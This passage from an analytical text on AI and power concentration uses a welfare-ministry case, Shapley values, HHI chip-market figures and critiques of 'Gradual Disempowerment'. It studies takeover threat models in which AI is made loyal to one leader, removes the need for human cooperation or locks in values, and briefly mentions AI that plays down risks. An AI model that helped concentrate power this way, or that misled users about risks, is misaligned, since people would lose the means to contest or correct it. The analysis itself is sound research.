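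The four modes don't distinguish between a state's own companies and foreign ones, and the chip rule is hard to analyse without that distinction. The rule weakens Moonshot, deprives some data centre owners of a customer, and probably helps American AI companies by slowing a competitor. It may weaken the Chinese state, which benefits from capable Chinese models, or give it a stronger reason to fund its own chips. An analyst can watch for the most likely further countermoves. For example, a company might spread its rentals over many data centres so that none seems to supply a significant amount.

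### The ministry's own sequence

A record of moves at the welfare ministry might start with the contract, which cleared the backlog and brought the company revenue. The ministry then let its trained caseworkers go. At renewal it asked for the model's error rate, and the company responded by doubling the price. The ministry threatened to cancel and was offered a small discount, so it signed at a higher price than before, without getting the error rate.

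The Pentagon's position was stronger than the ministry's in almost every respect. It had several other suppliers and six months to move, and Anthropic couldn't switch off the models it had already delivered. The ministry's company runs the model on its own servers, so the fear that Michael raised and then dropped would be quite realistic there. Different parts of the ministry also want different things. Its finance office wants a lower price, its lawyers want the error rate before the next appeal, and its minister wants no interruption before an election. If the company knows this, it can settle with the minister and ignore the lawyers.

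The most common mistake in this kind of analysis is to choose a starting date that settles who is to blame. The company looks like the aggressor if the ministry's record begins with the doubled price, but if it begins a year earlier, the ministry seems to have squandered its own bargaining position. In the Pentagon dispute, a record that begins with the ultimatum shows a government bullying a supplier, one that begins with Anthropic's refusal shows a supplier obstructing an army, and one that begins in 2024 shows a customer changing terms it had accepted for two years. An analyst can catch this mistake by moving the start back one exchange at a time until an earlier start no longer changes the conclusion.

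## Tracing how a shift in power spreads

The welfare ministry let most of its trained caseworkers go to save on salaries. This strengthened the company's bargaining position when its contract came up for renewal. Officials also came to rely on the company's statistics, and claimants lost the people who could have told them why a claim failed. A record of moves between the ministry and the company covers only the first effect. To find the others, an analyst has to follow the change from one pair of actors, or one kind of power, to the next.

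### A scheme for a single shift

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe each shift in six parts. The first three are the two actors (a "conflict pair"), the kind of power they are contesting, and which of them is normally ahead. The other three are a shock, the direction in which it moves power, and a policy that might restore the balance. The table gives two of their examples, and its last column applies the scheme to the ministry.

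| | Firms and people | States and people | The company and the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of power | Economic | Authoritative | Economic |
| Normally ahead | Firms | The state | The ministry |
| Shock | Market shocks and automation concentrate resources in companies | Emergency powers expand in a crisis | Most trained caseworkers leave |
| Direction | Towards firms | Towards the state | Towards the company |
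| Intervention | Redistribution and protection for workers | End dates and independent review | Keep deciding some claims by hand |

In the first example, software sets gig workers' pay, screens job applicants and monitors performance. It spreads faster than workers can organise, and each worker deals with it alone, so a group that might have bargained together breaks up. In the second, emergency systems stay in place after the crisis ends.

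Both of these shocks help the actor who was already ahead, but a shock can also help the weaker side. A severe labour shortage, for example, would move economic power towards workers. An analyst who can think only of shocks that favour the strong should look harder for exceptions.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expect one shift in power to lead to others. For example, an actor that controls information may come to control how people interpret events, which can then erode the legitimacy of public authority. But their scheme treats each shift separately and has no place to record how one affects another. They also call policy a set of "moves in an ongoing game" without defining the game. In game theory, defining a game means listing the strategies open to each player and the payoffs for every combination. Without these, analysts can use the scheme to describe a government that keeps its emergency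 powers, but not to predict whether a government will keep them, because that depends on what ministers would gain or lose.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows how specifying payoffs can produce a testable prediction. In its model, firms choose how much work to automate. A firm that lays off workers keeps all the savings on their wages, while the loss of their spending is spread across every firm. Each firm therefore does better by automating more, whatever the others do. They all do so, and both workers and owners end up worse off than if every firm had held back. The model predicts that firms that voluntarily agree to limit layoffs will break the agreement. It is very simple, with one industry, one period and identical firms, but a critic can at least see which assumption to attack.

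### Why institutions needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a mechanism for how shifts spread across a whole society. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
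2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
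6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to feed themselves.

None of these steps requires an AI system that wants power, so the argument can apply to systems like the ministry's, which doesn't count as an actor.

Their example from the economy is a cup of coffee. It exists because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and customers can buy it because they earn money too. Pay for work has stayed at around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, most wages would disappear and people's spending would have less effect on what the economy produces. In a mild version, people live well on investments or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

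Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideologies have needed people to believe them and pass them on. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write and spread ideas among themselves, a destructive ideology could keep spreading even after it ruined the people who believed it.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can refuse an order, and governments have to be careful not to antagonise their soldiers' families. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove these restraints.

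History gives this some support. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers shared power. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments needed large armies and taxes to pay for them. Industrial economies' need for educated workers is a weaker explanation, because schooling takes decades to pay off and any one factory owner would have gained little from it.

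However, von Knebel concentrated on transitions that rulers led or helped along, and left out revolutions, which probably makes usefulness look more important than fear. Earl Grey is believed to have said that his reform of British elections was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The distinction between usefulness and fear matters because automating jobs makes people less useful to a government, while automated surveillance and policing make them less frightening.

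Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, predicts that governments funded by AI profits would likewise lose their reason to look after people. It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. They are better examples of the mild version, in which people can live comfortably but can't vote out their rulers. Norway is a partial counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it has also kept taxing its citizens.

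### How one loss leads to another

Using one system to repair another can give the second system more power over people. If AI takes people's wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden onto the state. People who used to fund the government would depend on it, so the government would gain economic power over them just when it needed them less. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-generated media to protect the public also gains control over what the public hears.

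They add that the links between these systems can spread harm as easily as help. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies want profits, states fear falling behind other states, and some individuals want an AI companion without the stigma, so the pressure comes from many places at once and nobody has to plan the result.

The ministry's caseworkers decided claims, but they also taught new officials how to judge a medical letter, and some talked to the local newspaper. When the ministry dismissed them to save money, it also weakened its own expertise and the press's ability to report on it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo that describes a similar chain, in which institutions delegate more to AI because people are slow, human abilities decline as a result, and resistance becomes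 steadily harder.

People can also lose influence while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams are more efficient, they could win even when their work reflects human values less well. The caseworker who accepts an AI's refusal without reading it already belongs to such a team, and counting human jobs would not reveal this loss of influence.

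Chains like these are easy to write and hard to disprove, so the analyst should date every link. If officials were already relying on the company's statistics a year before the caseworkers left, the departures didn't cause that reliance. The analyst can test some links directly. For example, each year the ministry could ask the remaining caseworkers to decide twenty old claims without the system, then compare their answers with the tribunal's rulings. If they do as well as before, their skills haven't declined, and the chain fails at that link.

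### Would everyone lose?

Many critics accept that ordinary people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what the people directing it intend, money that no longer goes to wages will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The likely result would be an extreme concentration of power among humans. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either this or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

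In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter made a similar objection and asked for a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more AI. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment seemed possible even without strong legal rights for AI systems or a global war, but expected the limits on AI rights to break down first. The co-author added that investors already have little idea what their companies are doing. The commenter answered that those companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, which seems right.

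*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* then attempts such a story itself. In the story, about twenty companies and several rival blocs build AI. Firms gain an advantage by using systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power, and people adopt beliefs that excuse this. Most customers come to prefer AI that plays down the risks. Those who object use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. The essay calls this story more convincing than expected, but less convincing than the more familiar dangers.

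The claim that most people would lose leverage therefore has much better support than the claim that everyone would. An analyst has to establish whether the power went to AI systems or to a few thousand shareholders, even though a claimant might not care. If owners can still direct the AI, the analyst should count the power as theirs.

The critics' argument depends heavily on AI warning people in time. Another commenter pointed out that people can want incompatible things, such as a good future and not having to question a comfortable belief. An assistant that respects the second wish is doing as it was asked, even if the person suffers for it later. Developers could build assistants that press people to think harder, but those assistants would be steering their users.

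*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* argues that readers often accept the economic argument but don't engage with its implications for states and culture, or mistake it for a story they already know. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer readers who have followed every step and still expect the owners to stay in charge.

### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. It leaves out strikes, protest movements, political conflict and other ways societies push back against a technology. People also react to what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off a major social conflict before such AI exists.

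This is a fair criticism, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. But Jedlička lists forces that the scenario omits without estimating how strong they are. The list shows that events could unfold in more ways, some of which could be worse. The practical lesson for an analyst is to look for at least one opposing effect for every link in a chain. The ministry's dismissals, for example, might have produced a group of angry former caseworkers who had plenty of time and knew in detail how claims go wrong.

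*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* instead questions the first step. The argument assumes that today's institutions serve people well enough for corrections to work. If they don't, remedies that depend on those institutions may fail too. In the earlier example, appeals reversed only 4% of the ministry's refusals. If the old caseworkers' refusals were equally hard to overturn, claimants had little influence for AI to erode.

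People also disagree about when to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a gradual problem can mostly wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help. This would be good advice if people's ability to respond stayed constant, but the theory predicts that it will shrink.

### Does being needed protect people?

Some economists and AI executives hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, so that both will gain from cooperating. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) tests this hope with a bargaining model in which humanity and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People have two sources of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them: the fraction of output the AI would lose without their help, and the further fraction they could destroy if bargaining broke down. A deal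 can leave people better off than before AI only if these two fractions add up to more than the share of resources people need for that.

In Mohseni's worked version, the share of resources people need to stay as well off as before is one divided by the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of resources in human hands. If the factor is five, they need 20%. If the AI would lose 10% of its potential output without human help and another 5% in a conflict, people's leverage is 15%. This is less than the 20% they need, so no deal the AI would accept leaves them as well off as before. If productivity in human hands rises tenfold instead, they need only 10%, and such a deal becomes possible.

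In bargaining theory, each side is guaranteed only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, this could be less than they had before AI existed, and a sufficiently tough bargainer could push them down to that level.

Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that AI will come to need people less and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AI produces. New jobs for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on them need not end. In the model, being useful to the AI also doesn't guarantee a group any gain. If the AI can get the same help from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each receives only what it would have had without a deal. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it.

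### Sharing out the value of the benefit system

Suppose that running the ministry's benefit system is worth 100, and that each party needed to run it bargains over a share. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives each party the average amount by which the total rises when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join.

Before the AI arrives, running the system takes both the ministry's legal authority and the caseworkers' judgement, so whoever joins second adds the whole 100. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each adds an average of 50.

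Then the company offers an AI system that can replace the caseworkers. Three parties can join in six orders:

- Ministry, caseworkers, company: the caseworkers add 100.
- Ministry, company, caseworkers: the company adds 100.
- In the other four orders, the ministry arrives after someone who can decide claims, so the ministry adds 100.

The ministry's value is 400 ÷ 6, or about 66.7. The caseworkers and the company each get 100 ÷ 6, or about 16.7. The same method gives the other rows below.

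| Situation | Ministry | Caseworkers | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry and caseworkers need each other | 50 | 50 | – | – |
| The company's AI can replace the caseworkers | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | – |
| The ministry disbands the caseworkers | 50 | – | 50 | – |
| The ministry owns the AI | 100 | – | – | – |
| The AI can itself refuse, and all three are needed | 33.3 | – | 33.3 | 33.3 |

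The caseworkers lose two-thirds of their share before anyone is dismissed, because the ministry could now manage without them. The ministry does well as long as it can use either the caseworkers or the company. By disbanding the caseworkers, it loses 16.7 points of its own share and triples the company's. The salaries it saves may be worth more than the lost share, but the finance office probably didn't count that loss.

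Ownership gives the ministry 100 only if it can run and repair the AI without the company. If it still needs the company's engineers, the split goes back to 50 each. The last row would apply only to a very different system from the one the ministry rents. An AI that refused because the company had told it to would only be exercising the company's power.

These numbers measure how much each party is needed, and actual payments could differ considerably. Mohseni's result about interchangeable suppliers suggests that the ministry could play the caseworkers and the company off against each other until neither got more than its fallback. If the two bargained as one, they would get 50 between them. The 16.7 lies between these outcomes because the Shapley value treats every order of joining as equally likely.

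Claimants don't appear in any row. If the analyst added them, they would get zero in every row, because the system can run without their agreement and they have nothing to withhold. They need the system more than anyone else, but that gives them no leverage. If a court ruled that the system couldn't operate without the consent of a claimants' council, the council would be as necessary as the ministry and the company, and each of the three would get 33.3 in the third row.

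### Putting a date on it

A simulation from March 2026 estimates how long people have to respond. In the model, the leading AI companies' share of power grows with their technical lead, their market share and the value of the labour they displace. The public notices unemployment after about a year and a half, and laws follow about two and a half years later. Lobbying then weakens the laws. The model multiplies the strength of policy by one minus the degree of "elite capture", so if lobbyists have captured 90% of the process, a law has a tenth of its intended effect.

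In the base case, the chance to intervene ends around 2027, and the companies reach 60% of power, which the author calls the crisis threshold, around 2031. With slower job losses, they reach it around 2038 or 2041. The author puts the probability of a stable autocracy or its equivalent within twenty years at 55–65%.

An online forum automatically rejected the write-up under a rule against AI-written text, so the rejection is not evidence against the model. The author had anticipated several more substantial criticisms: democracies have broken up powerful companies before, opposition may grow as lobbying becomes more blatant, and rivalry between the United States and China could stop any one group from dominating. The author replied to the first that Americans still had economic leverage when they took on Standard Oil, whereas mass unemployment would remove that leverage even as it alerted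 the public. The author considered the US-China rivalry the best empirical objection and conceded that the model gives it too little weight.

The 2027 date deserves little confidence. It seems to follow largely from the fastest scenario for job losses, because it is 2031 minus the two delays, which add up to four years. The same subtraction gives 2034 and 2037 for the slower scenarios. The author chose the 60% threshold and would not be surprised if the dates were wrong by three to five years, which could put the end of the window anywhere from 2022 to 2032.

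The treatment of lobbying is also weak. The author says that the net force of policy can become negative, but the formula allows this only if capture exceeds 100%. The author derives the capture rate from the growth of lobbying budgets, including a sevenfold rise at OpenAI in one year. But a company that has only just begun to lobby can easily multiply its spending. Lobbying money is also a resource, and its effect on laws still has to be shown.

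The author did at least say that the forecast's estimate would fall if major countries strictly limited lobbying by technology companies before 2027, or if a court broke up a leading AI company before it came to dominate the market.

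## Measuring how concentrated power is

The March 2026 simulation set its crisis at the point where the leading AI companies hold 60% of power. A percentage needs a total, and nobody has a common unit for adding up effects of power as different as a doubled price and a missing box on a form. More modestly, analysts can score one actor's power over another, action by action, or count something that actors hold shares of, such as chips. Hardly anyone has produced such scores, while counts are plentiful and readers easily mistake them for measurements of power.

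### Scoring one relation

Kim and colleagues designed their AI Power Disparity Index to score relations between actors. They describe actor A's power over actor B with six entries, the first four from Dahl. The last column applies these entries to the welfare ministry, which is considering a rule requiring suppliers to accept an outside audit.

| Entry | What it records | The company's power over the ministry |
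|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A could use | The model, the servers, the error figures |
| Means | How A uses them | A threat to end the service |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | The price the ministry pays, the audit rule |
| Degree | How far A changes the chance of each action | 0.5 for dropping the audit rule |
| Cost to A | What it costs A to exert influence | Lost revenue if the ministry leaves |
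| Cost to B | What B loses by complying or refusing | An unaudited model, or a queue nobody can clear |

Dahl's formula for degree is a subtraction:

degree = P(B acts, if A intervenes) − P(B acts, if A does not)

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the ministry will drop the audit rule without any threat from the company, perhaps because the ministry's lawyers dislike the rule. If the company's threat raises that chance to 0.7, the degree of the company's power over the ministry is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

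The subtraction matters most when B would probably have complied anyway. If the ministry had a 0.9 chance of dropping the rule without the threat and was certain to drop it with the threat, the company's degree of power would be only 0.1. If the threat annoyed the minister and made the ministry less likely to drop the rule, the degree would be negative.

Nobody can observe either probability in a single negotiation, so an analyst needs comparable cases. Suppose forty ministries draft similar rules and suppliers threaten twenty of them. If fourteen of those twenty drop the rule, compared with four of the other twenty, the estimated degree is again 0.5. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 0.27 either way. The estimate will also be too high if suppliers mostly threaten ministries they expect to give in. It will miss any ministry that never drafts a rule because it foresees the threat.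 To detect this effect, the analyst could check whether ministries with a second supplier propose audits more often.

Kim and colleagues describe the cost to B as the cost of complying in their text, but as the cost of refusing in their diagram. A high cost of complying gives B a reason to resist, while a high cost of refusing gives B a reason to submit, so it is safest to record both.

### Why one total misleads

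Even a single relation produces several numbers, because each action in the scope has its own degree. The company might have a degree of 0.8 over the price, 0.5 over the audit rule and zero over the minister's choice of office furniture. An analyst might want to combine these into a total for the company, and then add its power over everyone else.

Kim and colleagues call it futile to seek one absolute number for an actor's power over many others. They allow for combining relations into an overall profile, but warn that the entries may not be comparable. The ranking of actors can also depend on how the analyst weights the entries. In a hypothetical example, one supplier has a degree of power of 0.8 over a ministry's price and 0.2 over its audit rule, while another has 0.3 and 0.6. If the two actions count equally, the first supplier is stronger, by 0.50 to 0.45. If the audit rule counts double,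 the second is stronger, by 0.50 to 0.40.

Adding across relations causes a similar problem. A supplier with a degree of 0.5 over one ministry and none over nineteen others has the same total as a supplier with a degree of 0.025 over each of the twenty, even though the first can dictate terms to one ministry and the second can barely influence any.

Kim and colleagues therefore want to publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each pair of actors and a written report on the details. They think some disparities are desirable, so they don't want to eliminate them all. Governments, for instance, should arguably have more power than technology companies to pass regulations.

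### Asking experts what to count

Somebody still has to decide which actors, actions and indicators go into the index. Kim and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. It would work like this:

1. The organisers recruit experts from industry, academia, government and civil society through their own contacts, then look for people of the kinds they have missed, such as staff of small technology companies.
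2. In an opening round, the experts discuss what such an index should capture and whether it is feasible. The organisers revise the framework in response.
3. The experts then answer specific questions about which actors to separate, which indicators suit each entry, where to find the data and what to do about gaps.
4. The organisers summarise the ideas and how much support each has, and repeat the questions until the answers stop changing.
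5. The organisers draft the index and ask the experts for final comments.

Anonymity is especially useful here because the experts have power over one another. A campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, and a professor may hesitate to contradict a company that funds their laboratory.

But stable answers can still be wrong. People may converge because they are tired or because the summary shows them what the majority thinks. Experts from technology companies would also help choose the indicators of their own industry's power. The organisers could partly address this by publishing each group's answers separately, so that readers could see whether only the companies' experts had rejected an indicator.

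A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends ten steps for building an index. Kim and colleagues completed the first, which is to develop a theoretical framework. Later steps include choosing data, weighting it and testing how much the result depends on those choices. Nobody seems to have built the index by December 2026.

They provisionally found that the biggest disparities lie between the technology sector and everyone else, with the technology sector gaining. Their evidence was cheaper hardware, rising private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are all changes in the bases of power, so they inferred power from resources, a pitfall they themselves warn about. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help a university or an advice centre. The finding may well be right, but it needs evidence that somebody's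 behaviour has changed.

### Squaring the shares

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. The analyst squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones.

According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share contributes 83² = 6,889 to the sum of squared market shares. If one rival held the other 17%, the total would be 6,889 + 289 = 7,178. If seventeen rivals held 1% each, it would be 6,906, so the total hardly depends on how many rivals split the remaining 17%.

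The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. A market split equally among five or six firms would score close to 1,800. The chip market is far above both thresholds. Officials use these thresholds to screen mergers, but they don't establish when a concentration of power should trigger action.

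The 83% itself depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates the quarterly sales of five chip makers. Its estimates for July to September 2025 give these shares, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Counted by | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | Huawei | AMD | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 77% | 7% | 4% | 7% | 4% | about 6,100 |
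| Computing power | 61% | 20% | 10% | 3% | 5% | about 4,300 |
| Number of chips | 38% | 29% | 21% | 7% | 4% | about 2,800 |

The number of chips is the least useful of these measures, because one of Nvidia's newest chips does as much work as several of Amazon's. Spending and computing power also differ, partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers, whereas Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's full price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Nvidia's gross margin at around 75%. Per unit of computing power, Nvidia's most advanced chip in the data costs about four times as much as the chip that made up most of Google's supply.

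Nvidia's share of spending partly reflects its ability to charge high prices. Analysts should therefore use spending to judge whether Nvidia can dictate terms, and computing power to judge whose chips could train the next model.

The estimates are also rough. For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom, and it is least sure about Amazon. Its model implied that Nvidia had sold 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the figure at three million, excluding China.

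On these estimates, Nvidia's share of spending stayed between about 77% and 82% in every quarter from the start of 2024 to the autumn of 2025. A figure of 83% for early 2026 is therefore plausible, if a little high. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) put Nvidia's share lower, at about 70% for 2025, and expected it to slip in 2026 as cloud companies and Chinese firms used more chips of their own design. In March, TrendForce (2026) forecast that servers with these custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030.

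Later figures on Google's chip shipments don't confirm that Nvidia is losing ground, because Google may only have kept pace with the market. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s (an older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit). A year earlier the figure was about 0.8 million, so shipments grew roughly 2.5 times over the year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold has also been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

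Competing chip designers depend on the same factories. Stead and Hobbs say that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, a share that would by itself contribute 8,100 to the HHI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* likewise describes AI chips as coming almost entirely from one company in Taiwan. If Google took half of Nvidia's customers, the market for chips would look much more competitive, but TSMC's position would be unchanged.

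### Who owns the computers and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because Meta and Oracle would together own only about 4%, yet Epoch AI lists Meta among the four largest owners. The five-company figure is safer to use.

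If the five had equal shares of 14.2%, they would contribute about 1,000 to the HHI. Their actual contribution was higher because their shares were unequal, with Google owning the most, largely because of its own chips. Still, ownership of compute is probably much less concentrated than chip sales. Since the five's overall share rose to 71%, they must have acquired more than 71% of the compute added over that period, but only slightly more, because the total grew so fast that there was far more new compute than old.

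Owners and users are often different companies. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, compute that an AI developer rents counts for the cloud company that owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, so they barely appear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of use in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
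|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody can be sure which was ahead. Google DeepMind's range is wide because Google also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers, and doesn't disclose the split.

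OpenAI's place in the table is evidence of what it can do, but its absence from the list of owners suggests that it depends on the companies listed there. A cloud company that also develops models could in principle put its own work first when chips are scarce. An analyst would need the rental contracts to know how much notice the company must give its customers.

The HHI also depends on how the market is defined. If these five developers are the whole market, the central estimates of their shares give a score of about 2,200, which is above the American threshold. But Epoch AI estimates that they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI at around 10% to 15%. Halving every share divides its square by four, so the five contribute less than about 560 to the HHI for world compute. A company that wants to look small will prefer to be measured against world compute, while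 its critics will prefer the five-developer market. The analyst should define the market by what customers could realistically switch to.

Counting by country gives yet another result. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Several competing companies can therefore own the chips while one government has legal authority over most of the buildings that house them.

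### Developing, supplying and deciding

Concentration needs to be measured separately for three things: the ability to develop the most capable models, the supply of chips and services, and decisions about what a system does and to whom. Nvidia's 83% share of the market, for example, concerns supply and does not show that a few firms decide how AI treats benefit claimants.

Suppose twenty ministries rent systems from ten suppliers, with two contracts each. The HHI for suppliers is 1,000, which suggests a competitive market. If all ten suppliers resell one developer's model, the HHI for development is 10,000, and a single update to that model could change decisions in every ministry. If each ministry still sets its own threshold for refusing a claim, control over thresholds is split equally among twenty bodies, and its HHI is 500. All three figures are correct, so people could disagree about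 whether "AI is concentrated" because each is relying on a different one.

The score of 500 is also the easiest to get wrong, because a ministry may have the right to set a threshold but lack the staff to judge where it should be. Counting how often ministries have changed a setting against their supplier's advice would be better.

A useful measure of concentration in AI development is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. In late 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, and Epoch AI both put the best open-weight models months, rather than years, behind the best closed models. Together with the chip figures, this means that capable models are spreading quickly even though very few firms supply the hardware.

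The short lag between open-weight models and the leading ones limits the power of the leading AI companies, since a customer who dislikes their terms can use a model a few months behind without their permission. But serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, so customers who switch to an open-weight model swap some of their dependence on the developer for dependence on a cloud company. Developers could also stop releasing new open-weight models, although they couldn't recall the copies people already have. A lag of a few months may matter a great deal in cyber defence but make no difference to sorting medical letters.

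The welfare ministry could find out which applies to it by running an open-weight model on a few hundred old claims and comparing the answers with the tribunal's rulings. If the model did well and the ministry had people to run it, the company's threat might raise the chance that the ministry drops the audit rule only from 0.2 to 0.3. The degree of the company's power would then fall from 0.5 to 0.1, even though its servers, revenue and market share had not changed.

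The reverse happened when the ministry let its caseworkers go, and the company's share of government AI contracts could again have stayed the same. If a measure stays flat while one side starts winning disputes it used to lose, it probably tracks resources rather than power. The ministry can check whether market share reflects power by listing its last ten disagreements with suppliers and seeing whether those with larger shares got their way more often.

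## Telling a dangerous concentration from an ordinary one

A supplier that wins eight of its last ten disagreements with a ministry clearly has power over it. A landlord also has power over a tenant, and few people would call that an emergency. Power has never been equal. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by an organisation that gives career advice, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and over 800 million live on less than $3 a day. But electoral democracies are home to over two billion people, and by the profile's figures each country's share of world income is a quarter or less, and each company's is below 1%. (The figure for countries is a close call. The forum essay *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* puts the American share of world output at 26%.)

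A useful test has to specify what, beyond inequality, makes a concentration of power dangerous. Otherwise an analyst may treat all inequality as dangerous and be unable to say which case to worry about first, or treat it all as normal and miss a real change.

### A test for the extreme case

Stead and Hobbs propose a test for the worst concentrations. One actor or a small group must acquire power through AI and use it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the result must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The table restates their list of mechanisms, which they don't consider exhaustive.

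| Part of the test | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring power | Unequal access to software | One country or company has the best AI. Its lead may grow slowly, widen quickly if AI speeds up AI research, or appear at once if someone hacks a system or makes it loyal to one person |
| | Unequal access to hardware | A few actors control the chips and data centres that others need |
| | Unequal advantage from AI | One actor combines AI with something others lack, such as a security service |
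| Disempowering a majority | Political | Coups, weakened democracy, captured regulators, targeted repression |
| | Economic | People lose income from work, or a few developers take most of the gains |
| | Coercive and military | Automated enforcement at home, or a military lead that cancels rivals' defences |
| | Epistemic and ideological | Whoever controls what AI tells people shapes what they know and believe |
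| Entrenching the result | Unitary leadership | A leader with loyal AI no longer needs the generals, officials or directors who could remove them |
| | Human redundancy | People can't bargain with work, military service or cooperation that nobody needs |
| | Entrenched superiority | A self-reinforcing lead prevents rivals from mounting a challenge |
| | Values lock-in | AI systems keep applying a leader's values after the leader dies |
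| | Technological dependency | Society can't function without the AI, or the alternatives have disappeared |

Keeping the parts separate keeps an analyst from concluding too much from one piece of news. If a company trains a far better model than its rivals do, that is evidence about whether it is acquiring power. The analyst still has to show that people have lost something and can't get it back.

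A concentration of power can do great harm without meeting this test. Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that repressive regimes and severe inequality already cause suffering and death. But they have global disempowerment in mind, so a dictator who used AI to rule ten million people indefinitely probably wouldn't meet it.

Human redundancy removes a ruler's need for willing soldiers and officials. It is the easiest mechanism to overlook because no law created this check on power. The forum essay says that such obstacles "were never designed; we inherited them". An analyst who lists a country's courts, elections and regulators might find them all still in place after these obstacles have gone.

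### A chip maker, a government and a ministry

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips by value, has clearly acquired power through AI. It is much harder to show that the company has disempowered most people. Its customers pay high prices, and it has influenced some policy. EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces board probe amid scrutiny of China chip sales lobbying* (2026) reports that it secured changes that let some chips reach China despite American restrictions. But most people can still vote, work and speak much as before.

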